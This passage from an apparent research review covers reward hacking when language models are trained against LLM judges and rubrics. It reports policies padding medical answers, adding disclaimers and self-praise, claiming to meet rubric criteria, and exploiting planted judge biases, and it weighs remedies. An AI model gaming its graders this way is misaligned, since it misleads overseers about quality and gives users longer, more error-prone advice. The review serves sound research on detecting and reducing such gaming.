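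To find out whether the policy learns to add filler, researchers would need to run the full training with and without the relevance term and count relevant and irrelevant supported claims at several points in each run. Chen and colleagues' main model gained 11.5 supported claims per answer during reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure how many of these helped answer the question. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's 54.4% of the time, up from 51.0% before reinforcement learning, so most of the additions were probably not filler.

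## Do policies trained against judges learn to add content while errors rise?

Policies trained against judges learn to add content, and the number of errors in their answers tends to rise too. In the most detailed study, one policy's medical answers nearly tripled in length during training, and three strong models rated them more complete but less accurate than before. It is less clear that a larger share of the claims became wrong, since the extra errors may just come from making more claims.

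Length growth is an old problem in this kind of training. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that policies trained against learned reward models gained much of their reward from longer answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to people. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a general explanation. A single score can't represent everything people value in an answer, but surface traits such as length raise the score, and a policy can produce those traits more easily than better reasoning.

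### How a rubric turns content into reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a rubric reward as a weighted sum over the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues divide that sum by the total weight, so the reward lies between 0 and 1:

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

Criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 if the judge credits the criterion and 0 if not. This version assumes positive weights, which all the criteria in their datasets have. If a criterion describes bad behaviour and has a negative weight, their full formula credits the answer for avoiding it.

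Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. An answer meets each of the first nine by mentioning a particular thing, and meets the tenth by containing no false statements.

| Answer | Mentions credited | No false statements? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Three more mentions | 7 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Three more mentions and one error | 7 | No | 0.7 |
| Three more mentions and five errors | 7 | No | 0.7 |

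The longer answer with a new error scores 0.2 more than the original, even though the judge makes no mistake. The error lowers the score by 0.1, but the three mentions add 0.3. Four further errors don't lower the score because the answer has already failed the only criterion they affect. Under a claim-counting reward, every additional false claim would lower the score instead.

Guessing also raises the expected score by the same arithmetic. If a mention adds 0.1 but has a 20% chance of introducing the answer's first error, and the correctness criterion is also worth 0.1, the expected loss is only 0.02. The correctness criterion would need five times the weight of a mention before guessing stopped raising the expected score.

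The example assumes that a mention is enough to satisfy its criterion. If a criterion requires a particular fact, a careful judge shouldn't credit a false version of it. But a medical answer could name the right drug and add the wrong dose. If no criterion covers the dose, a judge can penalise the mistake only under the general correctness criterion.

### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training, each from a different developer (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), graded the results.

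Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria, compared with about 92% for GPT-OSS-120B in both. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed, it was usually too generous. It gave credit when the panel did not on 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria.

To see whether the policies exploited this leniency, the researchers tested them on 300 questions every 25 training steps. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

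| Domain | Training judge | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine again started near 39% under the weak judge and rose by about 25 percentage points.

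The share could rise because false credits became more common or because real improvements ran out, and both seem to have happened. In medicine under the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. Its later gains must therefore have come from credits the panel didn't give. The percentages don't describe everything the policy learned, because a criterion counts as new again whenever the judge withdraws credit and later restores it.

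An outside benchmark, HealthBench, supports the panel. It grades answers to medical questions using criteria written by doctors, which GPT-4.1 applied in this case. The policy trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give a loss of about 20%.

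They also had a model classify more than 53,000 cases of undeserved credit. The three most common kinds are easy to illustrate with the question about sunlight:

- The criterion asks for the distance to the Sun and the speed of light, but the answer gives only the distance (33% of cases).
- The criterion asks for the exact speed of light, but the answer only discusses how fast light is (21%).
- The criterion asks for the travel time, but the answer gives only the figures needed to calculate it (18%).

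In all three, the judge credits something that the answer leaves out. The 65% shows that a policy can earn reward for a mention that is less complete than the criterion requires. It doesn't measure how often the judge misses false statements.

The gap between the two judges looks smaller when they are compared with human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues measured agreement with experts' pass and fail labels using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to both labels. The panel members scored 79 to 81. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the disputed credits may reflect habits that the stronger models share. However, the experts labelled ordinary answers from GPT-4, and a small weakness in a judge may matter much more once a policy has trained against it.

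### The same panel preferred the original without the rubric

A better judge reduces undeserved credit, but it can't add a missing criterion to the rubric. To test the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the strong-judge run's medical policy with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel graded both sets of answers once with the rubric and once without it.

The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Ties don't explain the reversal, since excluding ties, the published counts give 86.3% and 82.2%.

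The rubric's verdict barely helped predict which answer the panel would prefer without the rubric. Without it, the panel preferred the original in 304 of the 373 pairs where the rubric favoured the trained policy (82%), and in 51 of the 59 pairs where the rubric favoured the original (86%).

For the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change for the same policy on HealthBench questions.

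| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges gave higher scores for completeness and lower scores for accuracy, conciseness and relevance. Overall quality fell less with the strong training judge. In the medical run, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

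The rubric-free prompt favoured accuracy, though, because it told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. People who prefer thorough answers might choose differently. The rubric-free judges also penalised the trained policy much less on HealthBench, where its answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

### What the rubrics paid for

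Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics put too much weight on what a response should include and too little on what it should leave out. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by whether the judge had to check that something was present or absent. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

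The next table shows how often the answers met each kind of criterion, before and after training with the strong judge.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists items, such as symptoms | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
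| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The largest rise was in disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer. But much of the added content was more useful. When each category's gain is multiplied by its weight, specific facts account for nearly half of the overall improvement and disclaimers for about a fifth. The policy learned to state more of the facts that the rubrics called for, along with material that the panel disliked.

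In the last row, answers met the correctness criteria slightly more often after training, even though factual correctness fell. This may be because such a criterion is all-or-nothing. Most answers failed it before training, so they could gain more errors without changing the result, as in the last row of the ten-criterion example.

### More errors, or just more claims?

On the judges' rating scale, a 5 for factual correctness means one or two incorrect claims, and a 3 means three or four. If the judges followed the scale, the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 during training represents roughly one more incorrect claim per answer. The answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the same period, so errors may have increased more slowly than length.

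Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight training checkpoints. Both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect claims increased. To see whether the increase was related to the rubric, they compared each answer with the average for the same prompt across all eight checkpoints. This controls for prompt difficulty, since hard questions tend to produce both lower rubric scores and more errors.

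The table gives the resulting correlations, where 1 would be a perfect positive relationship and 0 none.

| Criteria met | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was about the same, as we would expect if each extra claim were as likely to be wrong as the others. On HealthBench, the number of these criteria met correlated more weakly with the number of claims (+0.17) and of incorrect claims (+0.07), and the error rate generally held steady or rose during training.

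For a patient, the number of errors can matter more than the error rate. An answer with three errors in 30 claims has the same error rate as an answer with one error in ten, but it gives the patient three chances to act on bad advice.

The correlations can't show that the rubric caused the errors. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty but not the effect of training time. Claims, errors and credited criteria all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none caused another. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they would need controlled changes to the rubric to establish the cause. They also had only enough computing power for one run per setting, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

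### A second group found the same reversal, but not in every subject

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly fills that gap, with three training runs per setting and policies of two sizes, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The training judge came from a different model family, Doubao. The researchers scored the medical policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is scored on a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

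With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the smaller policy's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, with all three runs ending between 24 and 29. The larger policy's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller policy's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required a referral that wasn't buried in text.

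Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the maximum length during training made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness stayed almost the same, at 27.1.

The damage looked much smaller when the judge, Doubao-lite, came from the same family as the training judge. Doubao-lite's scores showed coverage rising 17.7 points and appropriateness falling only 8.2, while DeepSeek's showed coverage rising 5.5 and appropriateness falling 28.1. The share of the doctors' criteria that Doubao-lite credited but DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after. A developer who checks a policy with a judge from the training judge's family could easily underestimate the problem.

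Like Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, DeepSeek is only a model. On criteria that doctors had also graded, its agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor. It did worse on complex answers, at 0.45 against 0.57, which is a concern because the answers here are so long.

The reversal also depends on the subject. Two judges compared the trained 4B policies with the original model, without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The last column gives the change in a general appropriateness score that DeepSeek assigned in all four subjects.

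| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original (%) | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original (%) | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 | +16.0 |

Both judges preferred the trained policy in writing, where more elaboration may be what the user wants. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek chose the trained policy in 262 of 300 science pairs, yet when it checked for redundancy separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained policy's preferred answers, compared with 35 to 42% for the original model. It evidently detected the excess material but gave more weight to completeness. The fault that the extra content outweighed here was repetition or unhelpful material, not a false claim.

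The study doesn't count factual errors in the trained policies' answers. It does report that the 4B policy's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%. This drop is small compared with the collapse in appropriateness, so training probably changed what the policy included in its answers much more than it changed its medical knowledge.

### Which planted biases does a policy discover?

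In ordinary training, a judge has many preferences at once, so it's hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues made this easier to see with CHERRL, their training environment in which a judge has one known bias. The policy's reward is

ordinary judge's score + α × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. Since the first judge knows nothing about the bonus, its score shows whether the answers are still improving.

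A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained separately with each of four preferences (for specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a specific format) on both VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The policy didn't learn to exploit the preference for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for the specific format on HealthBench.

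Wang and colleagues count hacking as starting at the step where the two scores separate and the planted feature becomes common in high-scoring answers. They compare that step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and poor answers, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. The last column compares the final policy's score on HealthBench or IFBench, a test of instruction following, with that of a policy trained without the bias.

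| Planted preference | Training data | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Benchmark loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| Specific words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |

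The policies learned to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the favored feature already appeared in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the qualities that made those answers good. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the policies took much longer to learn it, but it lowered their benchmark scores the most.

Once a policy has found a bias, how quickly it exploits it seems to depend on how easily it can write the feature. Most of the features became at least 40 points more common within 100 steps of the start of hacking, but the format spread more slowly. When told to produce each feature, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time with the format, compared with 95 to 100% for the other three.

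Only six runs succeeded, so the odds ratio may not be the real explanation. A policy can't earn a bonus for a feature it never writes, so it might take longer to discover features that are rare at the start, whatever their relation to quality. The bonus was also large, since a single phrase could add 0.5 to the reward, probably far more than most real judges would give for it. But the order of discovery stayed the same when the bonus was varied from 0.3 to 1.0.

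Self-praise also emerges without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy training against a rubric increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the derivation or explanation the user wanted was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75%). The search didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of those answers may have deserved their scores.

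CHERRL doesn't include a bias for length or detail, but its results suggest that a policy would find one quickly, because extra detail often appears in good answers and language models can produce it easily. The timing in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is consistent with this. In a repeat of the medical training, average appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, then to 23.8 by step 300, so more than half of the drop happened in the first sixth of training.

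### Which additions are cheap, and which have policies learned?

An addition is an easy gain for a policy if it raises the reward and takes little skill to write. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* directly measures the effect of additions on the reward. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and had the training judge score them again.

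| Edit | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asks for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing shows how much the score moves when the content stays the same, and by that measure the last three changes are too small to mean much. Naming a rubric item clearly raises the score. A policy could delete its most important advice, name one item from the rubric, and still score about six points higher. Adding a needless test goes unpenalized because no criterion prohibits it.

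The first row is surprising because no criterion asked for the added material. The material may have satisfied other criteria by accident, or the judge may have credited fuller answers more readily. The study doesn't separate these possibilities. The second would be a form of the leniency that plausible explanations produced in Cai and colleagues' judges.

How easily a policy can gain reward by adding content depends on the rubric. In science, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.8 points on average, and 195 of 300 such edits had no effect, because the criteria required things like a derivation. Adding real substance still raised the reward by 10.8 points. A policy trained on science therefore has to elaborate to gain reward, which takes more skill than inserting a term but can still make answers longer than necessary.

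In the training runs, policies learned several of these additions. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy added disclaimers, lists and specific facts, and the policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote much longer answers with more unrequested material. In *OPD Before RL*, responses included claims of meeting the rubric. Chen and colleagues' early experiments with a factuality reward produced general truths that didn't answer the question.

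None of these studies reports a policy learning to add unrelated remarks like CALM's sentence about pasta. The blessing phrases in CHERRL come closest, but the policy learned them because the researchers had set up a bonus for them. A policy would more naturally learn to add content that looks relevant, since such content can meet a criterion and resembles what good answers contain.

The evidence from these runs fits a simple explanation, in which the policy adds material because the rubric rewards it, some of that material is wrong, and the reward for another mention is larger than the penalty for the mistake. The runs also show no sign that policies learn to surround an error with detail so that the judge will miss it.

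## Which changes to a judge or its reward reduce the problem?

Several changes reduce the problem, but none removes it. Warning a judge about irrelevant text does very little. Scoring each answer alone makes verdicts much less sensitive to tone and wordiness. A reference answer helps a judge find errors if the judge follows it. To stop filler from raising a factuality reward, developers have to change how the reward counts claims.

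The table shows which effect each remedy mainly targets and what kind of evidence supports it. Tests on fixed answers are weaker evidence, because a policy in training may find additions that the experimenters didn't try.

| Change | What it mainly targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, self-reflection or worked examples | The pull of irrelevant text | Fixed answers |
| Scoring answers alone instead of in pairs | Outweighed errors | Fixed answers |
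| Reference answer | Unnoticed errors | Fixed answers |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Unnoticed errors | Training runs |
| Relevance filter | Errors outweighed by filler | Fixed answers |
| Relevance term in the reward | Errors outweighed by filler | Training runs |
| Penalty for each false claim | Outweighed errors | Calculation only |
| Stronger training judge | Undeserved credit | Training runs |

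### Telling the judge to ignore distractions

The simplest remedy is a longer prompt. Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt for their judges, which had become less likely to favor answers named in a sentence about hiking. The first is a warning to stay on topic and keep checking whether a detail helps answer the question. The second is an instruction to check the judge's own reasoning for bias, without saying which bias to look for. The third is a set of five worked examples. One example adds a short biography of the chemist Gilbert Lewis to a question about chemical bonds, then explains why the biography doesn't matter.

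The largest average gains in the study are 19 points for the warning and 27 for the worked examples. Both come from a different test, in which the prompt falsely claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer. The next table covers only distraction, for three of the judges on Truthy-DPO. Each cell gives accuracy when the hiking sentence named the correct answer, then accuracy when it named the incorrect one. If the judge ignores the sentence, the two numbers should be about equal.

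| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-reflection | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.44 / 0.74 | 0.42 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| R1-70b | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.61 / 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 |

The warning and self-reflection made almost no difference to Llama 3.3, the judge that the sentence swayed most. The worked examples raised its accuracy by 14 points in one condition and lowered it by 15 in the other. This shrank the gap between the conditions from 28 points to 1 and left both accuracies close to the 0.62 that Llama 3.3 scored with no distractor. So the examples seem to have removed its bias against the named answer, though Wang and colleagues treat such results as inconsistent.

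They didn't make it a better judge, though. Its accuracy averaged over the two conditions was 0.59 both before and after.

The sentence had moved the other two judges by only 4 to 6 points. With 100 items per dataset, that effect is too small to show whether a remedy works. DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.68 with either the warning or the examples, but GPT-4o's baseline varied by more than that between experiments in the same study.

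On chemistry questions, worked examples raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 12 and 9 points, although the distractor had lowered it by only about 4. The printed example is about chemistry, so the examples may have helped the model with the subject rather than with ignoring the distractor. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions fell 17 points when the distractor named an incorrect option.

The choice of datasets also limits the test. Wang and colleagues tried the remedies on Truthy-DPO and chemistry because judges had seemed most open to bias there overall. But distraction did the most harm on Emerton-DPO, where they didn't try the remedies.

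*Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias* tried similar prompts on arguments that look plausible but are flawed, a problem closer to hidden errors. It reports that a targeted prompt improved accuracy by up to 12% on factual tasks but only 1 to 3% on subjective ones, and that self-reflection did about as well.

Warnings may have had little effect partly because judges can often recognise a distraction without one, as GPT-4-Turbo did with CALM's remark about pasta.

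*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) proposes a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, that examines a judge's evaluation for signs of bias and writes an analysis the judge uses to reconsider. The detector needs no access to the judge's internal workings, so it can be used with commercial models that developers can't retrain. It requires another model and a second round of judging. The detector might catch a judge rewarding an answer for its length, but if the judge missed a wrong date because it never learned the right one, an analysis of its bias won't supply the right date.

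### Scoring answers alone

Changing the form of the judgement seems to reduce the problem more than changing the instructions does. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open judges the same answers, both in pairs and one at a time. The judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion and about 70 billion parameters.

For one experiment, they took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a public set of open-ended questions, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer and checked whether it now won. The rewriter could change the style but had to keep the facts, including any mistakes. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped in favour of the rewritten answer, averaged over the four judges.

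| Rewritten to be | Pairwise comparison | Pointwise scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5 | 9.0 |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2 | 9.25 |
| More flattering and polite | 34.9 | 9.7 |

The three changes were very different but flipped almost the same share of verdicts, so perhaps the particular style mattered less than having o3-mini rewrite the answer. Some of the original answers came from much weaker models, such as LLaMA-13B, and any rewrite by a stronger model might have improved them. The study didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have tested this. The difference between the two forms of judgement is still informative, because both used the same rewritten answers.

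A second experiment suggests where the difference comes from. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the rules. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, pointwise scores were identical in 85 to 93% of cases, but judges comparing the answers directly declared a tie in only 2 to 7%. A judge that almost never declares a tie has to pick a winner on some basis, and style was the only difference between these answers.

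The researchers then broke one, two or three of the rules in one answer and made that answer more assertive. Before the change in tone, pairwise and pointwise judgements both usually identified the better answer. Afterwards, pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the answer broke one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. The faults were in formatting rather than fact, but the judges could detect them before the tone changed. The assertive tone therefore either kept the judges from detecting the faults or outweighed them, even though the prompt told the judges to consider only the rules.

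Tripathi and colleagues recommend pointwise scoring for tasks with a clear standard, such as following instructions or being correct, but their leaderboard results are a reason for some caution. They used the scores to rank six models, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed considerably under pairwise comparison and moved less under pointwise scoring. But pointwise scoring had placed GPT-4 among the three lowest-ranked models, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model. A ranking can be stable because the scores ignore style, or because they are too coarse to reflect differences in quality.

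The same trade-off would appear in training. A judge that gives equal scores to two answers that differ only in tone doesn't reward the policy for sounding more confident, but if it also gives equal scores to a good answer and a slightly better one, it doesn't reward that improvement either. Pointwise scoring does take fewer calls to the judge. Scoring four answers separately takes four calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve.

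Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. On another dataset, a small Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases, and a larger one did so in 7.6%.

The results don't show that pointwise judges, which score one answer at a time, catch factual errors. In the studies by Tu and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, plausible reasoning led many of the pointwise judges to accept wrong answers. The rubric judges that rewarded longer medical answers were also pointwise. Tripathi and colleagues tested style, not added claims, and none of their four judges is a 2026 model.

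For outweighed errors, asking about accuracy separately is a more direct remedy. In Wu and Aji's study, this alone made GPT-4 rank short correct answers above long ones with several minor errors. A developer could also cap the score of any answer with a detected error at, say, 3 out of 10, however good the rest is. The cap would stop a judge from letting background material outweigh an error it had found, but it wouldn't help the judge find errors.

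### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer can help a judge catch errors it would otherwise miss, because the judge no longer needs knowledge of the subject. If the reference gives the time sunlight takes to reach the Earth as a little over eight minutes, the judge only has to compare that with the response's "about eight seconds". This fails if the judge relies on its own belief instead of the reference.

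Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question whose answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge graded two answers, one that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. It was supposed to accept the answer that matched the reference it was given and reject the other.

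The table shows accuracy in percent on SciQ, a set of science questions where most judges did worst. Each cell gives the result with the original reference, then with the replacement.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7 → 35.1 | 84.7 → 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
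| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the replaced reference, but errors get through when a judge accepts an answer the reference contradicts. Qwen2.5-72B must have done this too. Its 35.1% is the average of its accuracy on matching answers and on contradicting ones, so the two rates add up to 70.2%. Even if it wrongly rejected every matching answer, it correctly rejected at most 70.2% of the contradicting ones and accepted at least 29.8%.

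A random replacement is an extreme test, since few real references contain a name unrelated to the question. Plausible replacements are closer to what happens when a fact changes after a judge's training, and they led to smaller losses. On PopQA, which is mostly "who" questions, GPT-4o lost 11 points with plausible replacements and the other judges in the table lost less than 2.

Another result from the study is encouraging because it suggests that judges often follow a reference even when they would have answered differently. Lee and colleagues collected questions that a judge answers differently from the dataset. They compared its accuracy when given the genuine reference and when given one changed to match its belief, and found almost no difference. They conclude that judges can follow a reference when it agrees with them. But if judges had often ignored the genuine references, their accuracy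 would have been lower with those than with the changed ones. Judges probably hold weaker beliefs about questions they get wrong, and so are more likely to accept correction.

Other results fit this explanation. Judges followed replaced references more closely for facts that change quickly, and less closely when the replacement was a famous person. A reference therefore seems to work best when the judge is uncertain of the answer.

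Instructions also helped only partly here. GPT-4o lost 48.7 points on SciQ with random replacements. More direct instructions reduced the loss to 34.1, worked examples left it at 49.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2. With plausible replacements, the reasoning prompt reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning tends to strengthen GPT-4o's belief when the reference is very far from it. Yet the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B followed references much better than the ordinary version, so training a model to reason may have a different effect from prompting it to reason.

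GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Ignoring references may be a minor problem for the newest judges on short factual questions.

The larger limit is how little references cover. Someone has to write one for every question, and it usually contains only the main answer. If a reference gives only the travel time of sunlight, a judge can't use it to catch a false figure for the Sun's temperature three sentences later. An open-ended medical question may have no single reference answer.

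Giving a judge a source text can help it catch a false claim, but giving it a model's own account of how that model reached an answer can make its judgments worse, as happened when GPT-4o was given DeepSeek's reasoning.

### Checking each claim and discarding irrelevant ones

Claim-by-claim checking, the method behind FActScore and VeriScore, can catch errors that a reference doesn't cover. The judge gives each claim its own verdict, so it won't miss a mistake simply because it has too much to read at once. However, this requires many searches and verdicts. A biography with 28 claims needs 28 of each, and training that compares four such answers per question needs 112 of each.

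The method does not solve the problem of filler claims. A relevance filter tries to solve it by having a model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question.

Amatya and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how well such a filter works. For every 100 supported claims in an untrained model's answers to general questions, their filter removed about 20. Human checks confirmed 55% of the "irrelevant" labels, so about 11 of those 20 were filler and 9 were relevant. The checks confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels, so fewer than one of the other 80 was filler. By this estimate, the filter caught about 93% of the filler but also removed about 10% of the relevant claims. The estimate is loose because the human checks covered 300 claims from a different mix of answers.

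How much those mistakes matter depends on what the scorer does with a claim labelled irrelevant. It can discard the claim, or count it in the total but give it no credit. The table uses the score S/(T + 1) from Chen and colleagues' reward to compare the two rules on the earlier answer, which has five claims, one of them false.

| Case | No filter | Discard irrelevant claims | Keep them without credit |
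|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Five off-topic truths added | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.364 |
| False claim corrected | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Filter wrongly labels a true, relevant claim | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Filter labels the false claim irrelevant | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.667 |

Discarding irrelevant claims stops filler from raising the score but doesn't penalize it. If the filter labels a false claim irrelevant, as in the last row, the answer scores the same as if the policy had deleted the claim. A policy could therefore learn to make its riskiest statements in passing, so that they look like background.

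Keeping irrelevant claims in the total fixes that problem and penalizes filler. FActScore's human graders did this. But the rule also increases the penalty when the filter makes a mistake, and a filter that labels one in ten relevant claims as irrelevant would discourage useful detail.

Even a perfect relevance filter would let through some empty content, such as statements in Jiang and colleagues' biographies that are about the right person but obvious. A scorer would also have to detect claims that repeat earlier ones or give the reader no new information.

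The 93% estimate comes from answers that were not written to get past the filter. In training, a policy earns reward only for filler that the filter misses, so that kind of filler becomes more common, and the share that the filter catches would probably fall over time.

### Changing what the reward pays for

A developer can also change the reward without changing the judge. The best controlled evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained the same model with and without a relevance term in the reward. With the term, GPT-4o preferred the model's answers more often, but the answers contained about as many unsupported claims. One would expect this, since the term is meant to reduce filler and doesn't help the scorer find errors.

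An all-or-nothing reward, like the one in *Only Say What You Know*, prevents true claims from making up for a false one. But it may favour short answers too strongly. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, but an answer with 30 claims only 21% of the time. A policy could therefore raise its reward by leaving out claims that are very likely right.

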